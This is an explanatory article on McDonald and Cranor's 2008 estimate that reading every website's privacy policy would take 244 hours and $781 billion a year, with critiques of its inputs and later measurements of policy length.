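# McDonald and Cranor's Estimate of the Cost of Reading Privacy Policies

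## What did the study ask, and how did it reach $781 billion?

A privacy policy is a company's published statement of what personal data it collects, uses and shares. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated what it would cost if every American internet user read the privacy policy of each website they visited, once a year. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* put the time at 244 hours a person, worth about $781 billion for the whole country. Few people read privacy policies, and neither author expected the public to start.

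The study's question came from McDonald, then a doctoral student. According to Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, McDonald walked into Cranor's office and asked what would happen if everybody read all the policies on all the sites they visit. Cranor replied, "Don't be ridiculous, that would never happen," and then began to wonder why it wouldn't. A decade later, Cranor told a conference that even she doesn't spend 244 hours a year reading privacy policies, though she studies them and spends a lot of time reading them.

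It was still worth working out, because American privacy protection at the time leaned on a theory in which somebody does the reading.

### Notice and choice

The theory is called notice and choice. Companies disclose their practices, and users decide whether to accept them. Cranor (2013), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, traces it to the legal scholar Alan Westin and to a set of "fair information practices" that a US government committee drew up in 1973. Westin defined privacy in 1967 as people's claim to determine for themselves what others learn about them. The early versions of the fair information practices also limited what data an organisation could collect and how it could use them. According to Cranor, American industry reduced these principles to notice and choice, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, accepted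 the shorter version.

The FTC began to look at online privacy in 1995 and preferred from the start that industry regulate itself. In June 1998 its staff members Landesberg, Levin and colleagues reported to Congress on how that was going. They called notice the most fundamental principle, on the ground that a consumer who doesn't know a company's practices cannot make an informed decision about what to reveal. Choice, in their definition, concerned secondary uses of data, meaning anything beyond what the transaction itself needs: putting a customer on a mailing list, say, or passing the customer's details to another firm. Then they counted. Of 674 commercial sites in their main random sample, 14% posted anything whatever about their information practices, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. (McDonald and Cranor give the 14% as the share with comprehensive notice, which is a slip.)

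A month later the FTC (1998) told a House subcommittee that new government authority would be "appropriate and necessary" unless industry had effective self-regulation in place by the end of the year. The deadline passed without a general privacy law. In 1999 the FTC still described self-regulation as "the least intrusive and most efficient means" of securing fair practices, given how fast the internet was changing.

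Policies had spread by early 2000, when the FTC surveyed busy commercial sites again and found that 88% of the random sample posted at least one privacy disclosure, according to its report *Privacy Online* (2000). Only 41% met basic standards of notice and choice, even though a site could earn credit for notice by naming one type of data it collected and one use for it, and saying whether it shared any data with third parties. Staff who read the policies found many of them contradictory. The commissioners voted three to two to issue a report that asked Congress for legislation. Commissioner Thomas Leary dissented from much of it but not from the part about disclosure. In a statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), Leary argued that a badly informed shopper loses at most the value of the purchase, whereas a badly informed internet user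 loses privacy just by taking part in the market. Leary therefore backed "a legislative prod to ensure better disclosures".

Congress never passed the law. In October 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was not needed, as eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation* (2001) reports. At the time of McDonald and Cranor's 2008 study, the FTC had no general power to make companies post privacy policies, though a separate statute covered sites aimed at children. But if a company did post a policy, breaking it could count as a deceptive practice, and the FTC could act. It first did so online in August 1998, when it announced a settlement with GeoCities, a host of personal home pages with more than two million members. The agency charged that GeoCities had promised not to share "optional" details such as income and occupation without a member's permission, then disclosed them to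 outside marketers.

Enforcement of this kind keeps privacy policies accurate but doesn't make them good, so the theory relied on users to do that. In a 2002 speech that Cranor quotes, Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said privacy notices should be "a means of facilitating competition over privacy practices". McDonald and Cranor explain that consumers would read websites' policies and choose the sites with the best protection, and companies would improve their practices to avoid losing them.

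That is McDonald and Cranor's reconstruction, and it goes a little further than the FTC's own words. In the statements above, the FTC never asks anyone to read every policy on every site. But competition over privacy practices depends on a good number of people reading and comparing policies, and FTC staff eventually conceded that too few did. In *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change* (2010), they wrote that notice and choice had produced "long, incomprehensible privacy policies that consumers typically do not read".

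### Reading time as a payment

Economists also had reasons to like privacy policies. Buyers can check some features of a product in advance, such as its colour. They discover others only by using it, and some they can never detect, such as how much of a vitamin a food contains, which is one argument for nutrition labels. Similarly, a privacy policy lets customers check whether a shop sends junk mail before they hand over an email address. The policy also narrows the gap between what a company knows about its practices and what its visitors know. The textbook example of such a gap is the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell sound cars from bad ones refuse to pay full price for any of them, which hurts the sellers of sound cars.

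All of this assumes that people read the policy, but McDonald and Cranor observe that people who expect more cost than benefit from reading will sensibly skip it. They mean opportunity cost, the value of what a person could have done with the time instead. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1965 that the true price of a play includes the value the audience puts on its evening as well as the ticket price. Urban planners likewise count the hours drivers lose in traffic when deciding whether a road is worth building.

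McDonald and Cranor add the idea that reading time is a form of payment. Several scholars had proposed markets in which people would sell their personal data. Kenneth Laudon wanted a National Information Market, and Hal Varian suggested contracts that would release particular facts for particular uses over a fixed period. No such market appeared, probably because buyers would pay far less than most people would accept. By one estimate an advertiser might offer a penny for a name, and a full record of someone's browsing sold for about 40 cents a month. McDonald and Cranor therefore reversed the transaction, treating users who want to keep their privacy as paying for it with the hours they spend finding out which sites will respect it.

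The $781 billion is the estimated value of the time people would spend reading privacy policies. Nobody receives that value, including the company whose policy a careful visitor spends ten minutes reading. Most visitors don't spend that time, so the country was not losing $781 billion in 2008 and could not have recovered that sum by abolishing privacy policies.

### The reading estimate

The model is one multiplication. For the whole country,

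T = p × R × n

where p is the number of internet users, R is the time it takes to read one policy, and n is the number of unique sites a person visits in a year. Unique sites are different websites, each of which counts once however often the person goes back.

To estimate R, McDonald and Cranor measured the privacy policies of the 75 most popular websites, chosen from a list of the sites AOL search users clicked on most in October 2005. The shortest policy had 144 words and the longest had 7,669, about fifteen pages. The point estimate, their best guess between a lower and an upper bound, was 2,514 words. Reading that many words takes ten minutes at 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high school education. They thought ten minutes might be slightly low, because the policies are full of jargon and some people read more slowly on a screen.

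McDonald and Cranor estimated the number of sites using data from Nielsen Online, an audience-measurement company, which reported that the average American user visited 66 unique sites from work and 119 from home in March 2008. They put the overlap at 14 sites, which is hard to reconcile with Nielsen's overall average of 105 sites per person. They assumed that people read a policy on their first visit to a site. Since they could not know where people first visited those 14 sites, they assigned half to work and half to home, leaving 59 policies a month to read at work and 112 at home. This split affects the estimated cost of the reading time but not the total hours.

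A year is not simply twelve such months, because people return to the same sites. Nielsen had no annual counts, so the authors looked at how much the weeks of a month overlap. At work the average user visited 25 unique sites a week. Four weeks without a single repeat would make 100, but the monthly count was 66, and so they took 0.66 as the scale factor for work. At home the monthly 119 compares with a possible 160, which gives 0.74. They then applied these weekly figures to the months of a year, and called the result a reasonable starting point:

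- at work, 59 × 12 × 0.66 = 467 sites a year
- at home, 112 × 12 × 0.74 = 995 sites a year

Together that is 1,462 policies a year. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 244 hours per person, or 53.8 billion hours for the 221 million Americans then online. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours per person, which does not match its own tables.) The 244 hours come to 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent an estimated 72 minutes a day on the internet. By comparison, the average taxpayer spent 26.4 hours on federal income tax paperwork in 2000.

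McDonald and Cranor converted hours into dollars using two hourly rates, both multiples of W, the average hourly wage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put W at $17.93 for March 2008.

McDonald and Cranor valued an hour at work at 2W, or $35.86, because the employer loses both the salary and the overhead of keeping someone at a desk. They took that principle from the economic historian Timothy Leunig, who had studied how much time Victorian railways saved their passengers, and the factor of two from a 1992 handbook on product development. They grant that the approach may not suit people who work fixed hours or have no job. They valued an hour at home at a quarter of W, or $4.48. This multiplier also comes from Leunig's article, which drew it from studies of how much money people will give up to save free time.

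| Where the person reads | Policies a year | Hours | Value of an hour | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 467 | 78 | $35.86 | $2,791 |
| Home | 995 | 166 | $4.48 | $743 |
| Both | 1,462 | 244 | | $3,534 |

McDonald and Cranor multiplied a cost of $3,534 per user by 221 million users to get $781 billion. That per-user cost is about seven times the $508 price of a year of high-speed internet access in 2005.

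Less than a third of the reading is assumed to happen at work, but it accounts for almost four fifths of the total cost because an hour is valued eight times as highly there as at home. The dollar figure therefore largely reflects the value of employers' time, while the estimate of 244 hours does not depend on wages.

Around the point estimate the authors set bounds, by choosing lower or higher values for several inputs together.

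| Reading estimate | Lower bound | Point estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per policy | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Policies a year | 1,354 | 1,462 | 1,518 |
| Hours a person | 181 | 244 | 304 |
| Cost a person | $2,533 | $3,534 | $5,038 |
| National cost | $559.7 billion | $781 billion | $1.1 trillion |

The 8 and 12 minutes correspond to policies of 2,071 and 3,112 words, the average lengths in the shorter and longer halves of the sample. For the lower bound, McDonald and Cranor also used the smaller scale factor throughout and assumed that people first visit all 14 overlapping sites at home. For the upper bound, they did the reverse. They kept W and its two multipliers the same in every column, so the range reflects uncertainty about the length of policies and the number of sites, but not about the value of an hour. It is not a confidence interval, because no probability is attached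 to it.

### The skimming estimate

Hardly anyone reads a legal text in full, and earlier studies in Cranor's laboratory had shown that people scan policies for the one thing they want to know. McDonald and Cranor therefore made a second estimate, replacing R with S, the time it takes to skim a policy for an answer. They couldn't calculate S from a formula, so they measured it in an experiment.

McDonald and Cranor recruited 212 people online and showed each of them one of six policies. One was very short (928 words), one was very long (6,329 words), and the other four were close to the typical 2,500 words. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about the text, such as "Does the website use cookies?" McDonald and Cranor removed 44 outliers with implausibly long times, such as five hours on a task that usually takes twenty minutes, presumably because those people had stopped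 to do something else. They kept the very fast participants, reasoning that someone who finished in three minutes might just be good at the task. Both decisions tend to lower the measured times.

The median time for the whole task ranged from 18 to 26 minutes, depending on the policy. A policy almost seven times as long as another took far less than seven times as long to search. Surprisingly, this "skimming" was slower than reading, evidently because finding out what a policy permits takes more than reading through it. A 2,500-word policy takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but participants needed 23 or 24 minutes to answer questions about each of three policies of roughly that length.

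McDonald and Cranor used only the times for the first question, a warm-up that asked for the company's street address. The address was always in the last few lines of the policy, so participants had to go through the whole document to find it unless they thought to start at the end. Median times for this question ranged from four to eight minutes across the six policies, and the medians averaged 6.3 minutes.

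Their main reason, a good one, is that the time for the full task depends on how many questions the experimenter asks, so they could have raised or lowered the national cost by adding or cutting questions. They couldn't do that with a single question that sends people through the entire text. They also expected that anyone who read policies regularly would get faster at it, which favours a low figure. In an earlier study of theirs, 93 people answered similar questions about the same 928-word policy. They left out the first answer as practice, and the result was only six minutes. They later learned that participants typically spend between a third and a half of their time on the first question.

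The drawback of this choice is that people don't read privacy policies to find a street address. When asked why they read policies, participants named data security, the sale of their information, spam and ways to opt out, usually more than one of these. McDonald and Cranor therefore describe 6.3 minutes as a low estimate.

By the same arithmetic, skimming takes 154 hours a person each year and costs the country $492 billion, with bounds of 81 to 293 hours and $251.9 billion to $1.1 trillion. The full task, at 18 to 26 minutes a policy, would take between 439 and 634 hours a year for the same 1,462 sites, worth roughly $1.4 trillion to $2 trillion. Skimming costs less than reading in the published figures only because the imagined user wants to know one simple thing from each policy and stops on finding it.

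## How firm are the figures, and why do citations disagree?

In their tables, McDonald and Cranor put the reading at 244 hours a person each year, but in their conclusion they wrote "approximately 201 hours a year, worth about $3,534". At the study's average of about $14.50 an hour across work and home reading, 244 hours cost $3,534 and 201 hours would cost about $2,900, so 244 is the correct figure. The 201 is not a scanning error, because it also appears in a second copy of the paper with a different page layout.

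### The October 2008 draft

The figure of 201 hours probably comes from an earlier draft, which reached the press in October 2008. On 9 October, *Calculating the cost of reading online privacy policies* (2008), a post on a Canadian privacy blog, put the national cost at $365 billion. Three days later, Quinn's *You Can't Afford to Read the Fine Print* (2008) reported 200 hours a person. Rapoza's *Privacy Policy Is an Oxymoron* (2008) gave a national total of "44.3 billion minutes", which must be a slip for hours. Divided among the 221 million users, 44.3 billion hours comes to 200 hours each, whereas 44.3 billion minutes would give each user time for only about twenty policies a year.

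The paper appeared in a 2008 journal volume, but McDonald and Cranor cite a Nielsen page they consulted on 26 February 2009, so they were still revising it months after those reports. We can only infer that the 201 was left over from the draft, but the published abstract supports this. It still has the draft's lower bound of 119 sites a year, although the lower bound in the final table is 1,354.

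The fullest account of the draft is Dark Reading's *Research paper seeks to quantify loss of time*. It gives ranges of 119 to 2,220 sites, 16 to 444 hours, and $71 to almost $7,000 per person. The low end matches someone who visits the same 119 sites from home every month and none from work. Reading those sites' policies at eight minutes each takes 16 hours, worth $71 at the home rate. The high end of 2,220 sites is twelve times 185, the sum of Nielsen's monthly figures for work and home, as if every site were new every month.

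The low end of the draft's range apparently assumed that people visit no new sites after the first month, and the high end that they visit only new ones. In the published version, McDonald and Cranor instead used a scale factor for repeat visits, which narrowed the range to between 1,354 and 1,518 sites. They had no annual browsing data for either version, so the narrower range reflects a new assumption rather than a more precise estimate.

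The change also removed a concession about people who think their only serious risk online is losing up to $50 to credit card theft. According to Out-Law News' *Average privacy policy takes 10 minutes to read, research finds*, McDonald and Cranor wrote in the draft that policies were not worth reading for these people even at the lower bound, "though it may be worth skimming them". The draft's lower bound for skimming was six hours a year, worth about $27 at home. In the published paper, the lowest cost of skimming is $1,140.

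The press also disagreed about the draft's national total. Out-Law News gave $652 billion, which fits a cost of nearly $3,000 for each of 221 million people. Dark Reading and MediaPost's *The Real Threat To The Economy* both gave $365 billion along with the same $3,000 figure, but that total works out to only about $1,650 a person.

One possible explanation is that an early version counted fewer people as reading at work. At the middle of the draft's site range, reading costs about $2,370 a person at work and $580 at home. If 221 million people read at home but only 100 million also read at work, the total is $365 billion. An inconsistency in the published paper also supports this explanation. McDonald and Cranor wrote that American online sales in 2007, about $260 billion, exceeded the cost to businesses of their employees' reading, but their own table puts that cost at $617 billion. With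 100 million people reading at work, the cost would have been $237 billion, which is less than online sales. This remains a guess, because 100 million is just the number that fits these figures.

Cranor's website has hosted a file with "authorDraft" in its name, but it seems to be a later version. In a University of Waterloo lecture, Kami Vaniea links to the file as the source for a cost of $1.1 trillion a year, which is the upper bound in the published paper.

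### Seventy-six work days

The best-known error is in Alexis Madrigal's 2012 description of the study in *The Atlantic*, in a passage that the blog post *User consent to privacy policies is a fiction* (2012) reproduces. Madrigal correctly reported ten minutes per policy, 1,462 sites and 53.8 billion hours for the country, but wrongly wrote that the reading would take each person 25 days of the year, or 76 eight-hour work days.

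At eight hours a day, 76 work days are 608 hours, whereas 244 hours take about 30 days. For the total to reach 76 days, each policy would have to take 25 minutes, and the national total would be about 134 billion hours. People in the study's skimming experiment needed 23 or 24 minutes to answer all the questions about a policy of typical length. Madrigal may have used a time from that experiment, though nothing in the passage confirms it.

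The 76-day figure spread anyway. Time's *You'd Need 76 Work Days to Read All Your Privacy Policies* paired it with $781 billion, which is the cost of 30 days of reading. ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies* covered the same *Atlantic* article but gave 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. Carnegie Mellon, McDonald and Cranor's own university, also published inconsistent figures. In *Website Sheds Light on Shortcomings of Privacy Policies*, Tkacik (2016) wrote for the university that studies had projected "over 600 hours", which looks like the 76 days converted back into hours. A year later, Tkacik gave the figure as 244 hours.

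New Hampshire Public Radio's *To Read All Those Web Privacy Policies, Just Take A Month Off* (2012) rounded the time up to about 250 hours and quoted Cranor's own estimate of "200 to 250 hours a year", a range that includes the figures in both the paper's tables and its conclusion. Anyone who cites 181 hours is presenting the lower bound of the time estimate as the finding. Vaniea did the same with the upper bound of the cost estimate, $1.1 trillion.

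McDonald and Cranor call their policy length of 2,514 words a mean in the text and a median in the table, and journalists have used both terms. It must be the median, because the averages for the shorter and longer halves of the sample put the mean close to 2,590. The mean is better for calculating the total time needed to read many policies, but using it would add only eight or nine hours a year.

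### The number of sites

None of these mistakes affects the 244-hour estimate. The number of sites is a more serious problem. The recalculations from here on use McDonald and Cranor's inputs but do not appear in the paper.

McDonald and Cranor attribute Nielsen's low overall average, 105 sites a month, to overlap, because a person who uses Google both at work and at home has visited only one site. Overlap explains why the overall average is below 185, the sum of the home and work averages, but not why it is below the home average of 119, since nobody visits fewer sites in total than they visit from home. The three averages must describe different groups of people, perhaps those who went online at home, those who went online at work, and everyone. McDonald and Cranor seem to have read the 105 as the number of sites visited only from home, which is how they arrived at an overlap of 14.

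McDonald and Cranor applied a figure of 171 sites a month to all 221 million users, although Nielsen's average for all users was 105. At 105 sites a month, using the study's own scale factors, each user would encounter 832 to 932 policies a year and need 139 to 155 hours to read them.

The scale factor probably makes the yearly count of sites too high as well. It measures how much the weeks of one month overlap, but McDonald and Cranor applied it to twelve months. Over a longer period, a larger share of visits are to sites a person has already seen. Between one week and four, the list of work sites grew from 25 to 66, or 2.64 times. If it kept growing by that ratio with every fourfold increase in time, a year's list would be 5.7 times as long as a month's. The study makes it 7.9 times as long. Extrapolating by the first method for both work and home gives about 1,130 sites and 188 hours of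 reading a year.

This isn't certain, because regular favourites make up a smaller share of a month's list than of a week's, which has the opposite effect. If people kept finding new sites as fast as they did in the second, third and fourth weeks, they would visit roughly 2,000 different sites in a year. But that assumes they never return to, say, an airline's site they last used in the spring, which seems unlikely.

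McDonald and Cranor checked their figures against one outside study. In that 2008 study, by Harald Weinreich and colleagues, 25 people visited an average of 390 different sites over an average of 105 days. If those people had visited only 112 sites a month, McDonald and Cranor's figure for home browsing, nearly every site would have been new each month. McDonald and Cranor thought it more likely that the 25 people, who were acquaintances of the researchers, browsed more than most. They drew no firm conclusion but suggested that their own estimates were, if anything, conservative.

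But the model's user visits 171 sites a month, not 112. If the 25 people had kept finding new sites at the same pace for a whole year, they would have reached about 1,360, fewer than the model's figure of 1,462 for the average American. This suggests that the study's count is too high, though a sample of 25 is too small to be sure.

McDonald and Cranor measured the length of the privacy policies on the 75 most popular sites because users were most likely to encounter those policies. That sample would suit a model that counted visits, but theirs counts each site once, so nearly all of its 1,462 sites are less popular ones whose policies they didn't measure. Some of those sites may have had short policies or none.

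### The price of an hour

The dollar total depends even more on the value assigned to an hour, since the 32% of policies read at work account for 79% of it. If an hour at work were valued at a quarter of the average wage, like an hour at home, the national cost would be about $241 billion. If every hour were valued at the full average wage, the cost would be $965 billion, which is more than the published figure.

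McDonald and Cranor also assume that all 221 million users read 467 policies a year at work, although many of them must have been retired, at school or in jobs without a computer. If half of the users read at work, the total falls to about $473 billion. W is only a rough fit. It covers production and nonsupervisory workers in private firms, which leaves out better-paid managers. It is also pay before tax, whereas McDonald and Cranor describe both multipliers as multiples of take-home pay.

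| Change to the study's calculation | Hours a person | National cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 244 | $781 billion |
| 105 sites a month, same split between work and home | 139–155 | $444–498 billion |
| List of sites grows over the year as it did from week to month | 188 | $575 billion |
| Half of users read at work | 205 (average) | $473 billion |
| Every hour worth a quarter of W | 244 | $241 billion |
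| Every hour worth W | 244 | $965 billion |
| 105 sites a month and a quarter of W | 139–155 | $137–154 billion |
| 24 minutes a policy | 585 | $1.9 trillion |

In every row, a person who reads all the policies spends well over a hundred hours a year on them, while the dollar estimate varies more than tenfold. The claim that reading them all is impractical is therefore much firmer than the dollar estimate.

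The last row replaces the ten-minute reading time, which doesn't allow for legal language, with roughly the time people spent on the full skimming task. Other assumptions also make the estimate too low. It assumes people read each policy once a year, even if the company changes it in between. It also leaves out comparison shopping, which the FTC's theory of competition over privacy requires. McDonald and Cranor thought comparison might roughly double the cost, depending on how many sites have substitutes, as a bookshop does and Wikipedia doesn't.

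McDonald and Cranor also noted reasons the cost might be lower. Sites with the same owner may share a policy, although a merged policy may be longer. People who worry only about credit card theft can skip the policies of sites that never ask for a card number.

### The comparison with online advertising

McDonald and Cranor compared their $781 billion estimate with the roughly $21 billion in US online advertising revenue in 2007. They argued that, under existing policy, users were expected to give up time worth that much to protect themselves from "an industry worth substantially less". In the abstract, they also suggested that targeted online advertising "may have negative social utility", meaning that it might do society more harm than good.

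The comparison is flawed because advertisers paid the $21 billion, while users never spent the $781 billion. If nobody reads the policies, the cost of reading them can't be a loss that advertising causes. The two amounts also differ in scope, since the reading estimate includes sites without advertising. McDonald and Cranor acknowledge that many, but by no means all, privacy concerns stem from advertisers.

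Revenue is also a poor measure of what advertising is worth. McDonald and Cranor point out that sales from direct mail are about ten times the cost of the mailings, and that spending on online advertising similarly understates the full market. If the same ratio held online, $21 billion of advertising would produce $210 billion in sales. That is still far below $781 billion, but it is close to the $241 billion from valuing every hour at a quarter of W, and above the $137–154 billion from also using 105 sites a month. The result of the comparison therefore depends on the value given to an hour and the number of sites. This doesn't show that advertising is worthwhile, because sales are not the same as benefit to society.

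McDonald and Cranor were more careful in their discussion than in the abstract. They said that they were not calling for a ban on online advertising, that some users benefit from targeted suggestions such as Amazon's book recommendations, and that a full accounting of advertising's effect on welfare was beyond the paper's scope. They made the comparison because, in their view, any such accounting should include the time it takes to read privacy policies. They judged the balance between users' costs and the industry's benefits to be "out of kilter", at least under the FTC's solution, in which users read the policies.

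The comparison is a fair criticism of that solution, because a regulator that relies on people to read policies should ask what the reading would cost and whether the protection is worth it. It is much less useful for judging advertising as it actually operates, since people who skip the policies don't spend that time, and neither the $781 billion nor the $21 billion includes the value of the privacy they lose.

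## What have later measurements found?

Researchers have measured privacy policies many times since 2008, some on samples thousands of times larger than McDonald and Cranor's 75. They have studied the number of different websites a person visits in a year much less often. No later study seems to have re-estimated that number and repeated the whole calculation. The fullest update multiplies a new policy length by the original estimate of 1,462 sites.

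### Policies have grown

*Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) examined 56,416 different policy texts from 1996 to 2021, with the older ones recovered from the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. The average policy grew from 1,146 words in 2000 to 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021. At 250 words a minute, the 2021 average takes 17 minutes to read, and the longest policy, Microsoft's, takes 152 minutes.

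At 17 minutes each, reading the policies of 1,462 sites would take more than 400 hours a year. Wagner's method gives 190 hours for 2008, so the reading time more than doubled by a consistent method. All of the increase comes from longer policies, since Wagner kept the number of sites fixed at 1,462. The rise is only about two thirds when measured from McDonald and Cranor's original estimate of 244 hours. Their estimate is probably higher than Wagner's for 2008 because they measured the 75 most popular sites, while Wagner covers 996 for that year.

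Privacy laws probably caused some of the growth. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Between March and June 2018, policies that mention the GDPR grew by an average of 928 words, compared with 159 for other policies. The same thing happened when California's consumer privacy law took effect in 2020. Policies also became harder to read. Wagner rated 41.6% of the 2021 texts as best suited to university graduates, so 250 words a minute is a generous assumption for most people.

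### The choice of sites

Libert (2018), in *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection*, scanned the million most popular websites in October 2017 and extracted the privacy policies of 207,000 of them. The policies averaged 1,404 words, or 5.6 minutes of reading, a third of Wagner's figure for 2021.

Wagner's average for 2018 was already 3,200 words, so policies did not triple in length in under four years. The averages differ mainly because the two studies sampled different sites. Libert's list includes sites down to the millionth most popular and weights them equally, while almost all of Wagner's 2018 policies came from higher-ranked sites. Popular sites tend to have longer policies, perhaps because they have teams of lawyers to write them, as Libert suggests. Wagner also discarded texts of under 100 words and followed links from short summaries to the full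 policy, which both raise the average.

*Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) measured popular and obscure sites by the same method. Across more than 100,000 sites, the median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. Among the thousand most popular sites, the median was 3,303 words in 2018, close to Wagner's average for that year. The two low figures and the high one are therefore compatible. The evidence that policies grew is stronger than the evidence for any particular length, since they grew substantially in both the broad sample and the popular one.

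To show how much the choice matters, the table applies each study's average policy length to the same 1,462 sites, with a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Only the first and last totals come from the studies themselves.

| Study | Sites measured | Words per policy | Minutes per policy | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Cranor, 2008 | 75 most popular | 2,514 | 10 | 244 |
| Libert, 2017 | 207,000 of the top million | 1,404 | 5.6 | 137 |
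| Amos and colleagues, March 2019 (average as given by Wagner) | Over 100,000, popular and obscure | 2,178 | 8.7 | 212 |
| Wagner, March 2021 | Mostly popular | 4,191 | 17 | Over 400 |

Most of the 1,462 sites must be obscure, so an average for popular sites is probably too high. An average for the top million is probably too low, because people don't pick sites from that list at random. Even if people still visit 1,462 sites, it is therefore unclear whether the total today is above or below 244 hours.

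### One site, several policies

Libert's best-known figure is 84.7 minutes, much larger than 5.6 minutes. It is the average time it would take to read a site's own policy and those of the third parties collecting data there. Most web pages load material from third parties, such as advertising networks, which can record the visit and have their own privacy policies. Libert examined the policies of 25 prominent third parties and found an average length of 3,882 words. Without Microsoft's policy, which has 25,367 words, the average is about 3,000.

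Multiplying 84.7 minutes by 1,462 sites gives more than 2,000 hours, about a full working year, but overstates the reading time because it counts the same companies' policies repeatedly. Google alone could track 83% of the sites, and a user needs to read its policy only once. Libert notes that the 84.7 minutes apply only to the first site where a user meets a given set of policies. All 25 third-party policies together come to about 97,000 words, or six and a half hours of reading.

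A more serious problem is that the reader wouldn't know which policies to look for, because site policies often don't name the companies collecting the data. They named the recipient in only 14.8% of the data transfers that Libert could trace to a known company. For the 19 third parties without a consumer service, the average was below 1%.

A single company may have several policies. Amos and colleagues found that more than 20% of sites had a policy that linked to at least one other. Xian, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, collected the policies of 2,069 US banks and found that 45.3% of the banks had more than one. The median combined length of a bank's policies was only 769 words, but it was 4,017 at the largest banks. Among banks with several policies, 55.2% stated in the standard federal notice that they did not share data with third parties for marketing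 but described such sharing in another document, so a customer who saved time by reading only the short notice would have been misinformed.

### More recent figures

The highest recent estimates come from very small samples of very popular sites. NordVPN (2023), a company that sells privacy software, measured the privacy policies of the 20 most visited sites in each of 19 countries. The US policies averaged 6,938 words, or 29 minutes of reading. NordVPN applied that average to the 96 sites a person visits in a month and got 46.6 hours. This is probably too high, because most of those 96 sites are outside the top 20. Australia's competition regulator published almost the same numbers (6,876 words, 29 minutes and 46 hours a month) in a report covered by ACS's *Australians lack visibility and control of their own data*, so the two may share a source.

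Two other Australian figures count something different. *Average Australian must consent to 467,000 words worth of privacy policies*, which reports a survey by the consumer group CHOICE, found that a typical Australian has agreed to 116 privacy policies at any one time and would need about 31 hours to read them. This count leaves out the many sites people visit without signing up. The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *Australians can lose 14 and a half hours a day* (2024) reports that reading the policies for the services a person uses in one day would take 14 hours. The comparison behind that figure followed eight Australians and one European for 24 hours, as CHOICE's *Who has 14 hours to read privacy policies?* explains. The daily figure can't be scaled up to a year, because people use many of the same services every day.

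Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, studied the policies of 11 AI chatbot providers up to August 2025. They left out the main policies of Google and Meta, which cover far more than AI. Across all versions of the remaining policies, the average length was 3,346 words and the median was 2,901. They call this substantially longer than ordinary software policies, but their baseline is the broad 2019 sample from Amos and colleagues. Chatbot policies are not unusually long compared with those of popular websites, and Wagner's 2021 average was higher.

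Privacy information is scattered and changes often. Besides the policies, Tao and colleagues found 52 supplementary documents on privacy, including 24 help articles from Anthropic alone. OpenAI's policy went through 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, about five a year, so someone who read it once a year would miss most versions.

Not every recent count is high. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) covers 91 shopping sites, most with policies in both Arabic and English, and reports an average length of about 1,943 words, with a range of 19 to 11,761. Four of the supposed policies had nothing to do with privacy.

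### The cost with a new length

McDonald and Cranor's dollar figure is easy to update in form. With 467 sites at work, where an hour counts as twice the average wage W, and 995 at home, where it counts as a quarter of W,

2 × 467 + 0.25 × 995 ≈ 1,183

so the annual cost per person is

W × t × 1,183

where t is the number of hours it takes to read one policy. Using the original ten minutes and $17.93 gives $3,535, which differs from the published $3,534 only because of rounding.

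At Wagner's figure of 4,191 words, a policy takes 0.279 hours to read, which makes the cost about 330 × W, where W is the hourly wage. That is roughly $5,900 at the 2008 wage, and using the current wage for W would update that part of the estimate as well.

The result would still not be today's cost, because it would combine a current wage with policies from 2021 and browsing from March 2008. It would also keep the old hourly values and split between work and home, which remote work has since blurred. The choice of sites matters as much as before. With Libert's average policy length, the cost falls to about 111 × W, or $2,000 at the 2008 wage.

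### What people do instead

Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, so people don't actually spend the time that McDonald and Cranor estimated. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this by asking people to join a fictitious social network. *Bolder is Better* (Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler, 2021) reports that only 26% of participants opened the network's privacy policy, and that they spent an average of 74 seconds on it. The policy had 7,977 words and would take more than 28 minutes to read, so a normal reader would get through about 4% of it in that time.

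Signing up for a service gives people a reason to look at the privacy policy, and even fewer do so when they are only visiting a site. Ebert and colleagues cite an experiment with a fictitious search engine in which none of the 120 participants clicked on the privacy policy. At Yahoo in 2002, about 0.3% of users read the policy, rising to 1% after a public dispute over privacy. If the 0.3% rate held everywhere, a person who visited 1,462 sites a year would read four or five policies. At ten minutes each, that would take less than an hour, compared with 244 hours in the model.

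Length is only part of the reason. In another experiment that Ebert and colleagues describe, the policy had 451 words and appeared on the screen without people having to click. They spent about a minute on it, nearly as much time as the social network's users spent on a text almost 18 times as long. People evidently read short notices more thoroughly, but only if they see them.

### Software that reads for the user

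Efforts to have software check privacy policies for users predate the 2008 estimate. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a 2002 web standard, let a site publish its privacy practices in a machine-readable format. A browser could fetch this information, compare it with the user's preferences and display the result. If P3P had worked, the reading time per policy would have fallen almost to zero.

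P3P failed for several reasons. According to Wagner, no law required sites to use it, many of the coded policies contained errors that companies seldom corrected, and nothing ensured that the code matched the written policy or the site's behaviour. About 5% of policies mentioned P3P in 2004, mostly to say that the written text overrode the coded version. Pan, LaChance and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 290 papers on privacy documents, blame a lack of adoption by the major browser makers. McDonald and Cranor, however, wrote in 2008 that popular browsers supported P3P but most users were unfamiliar with it.

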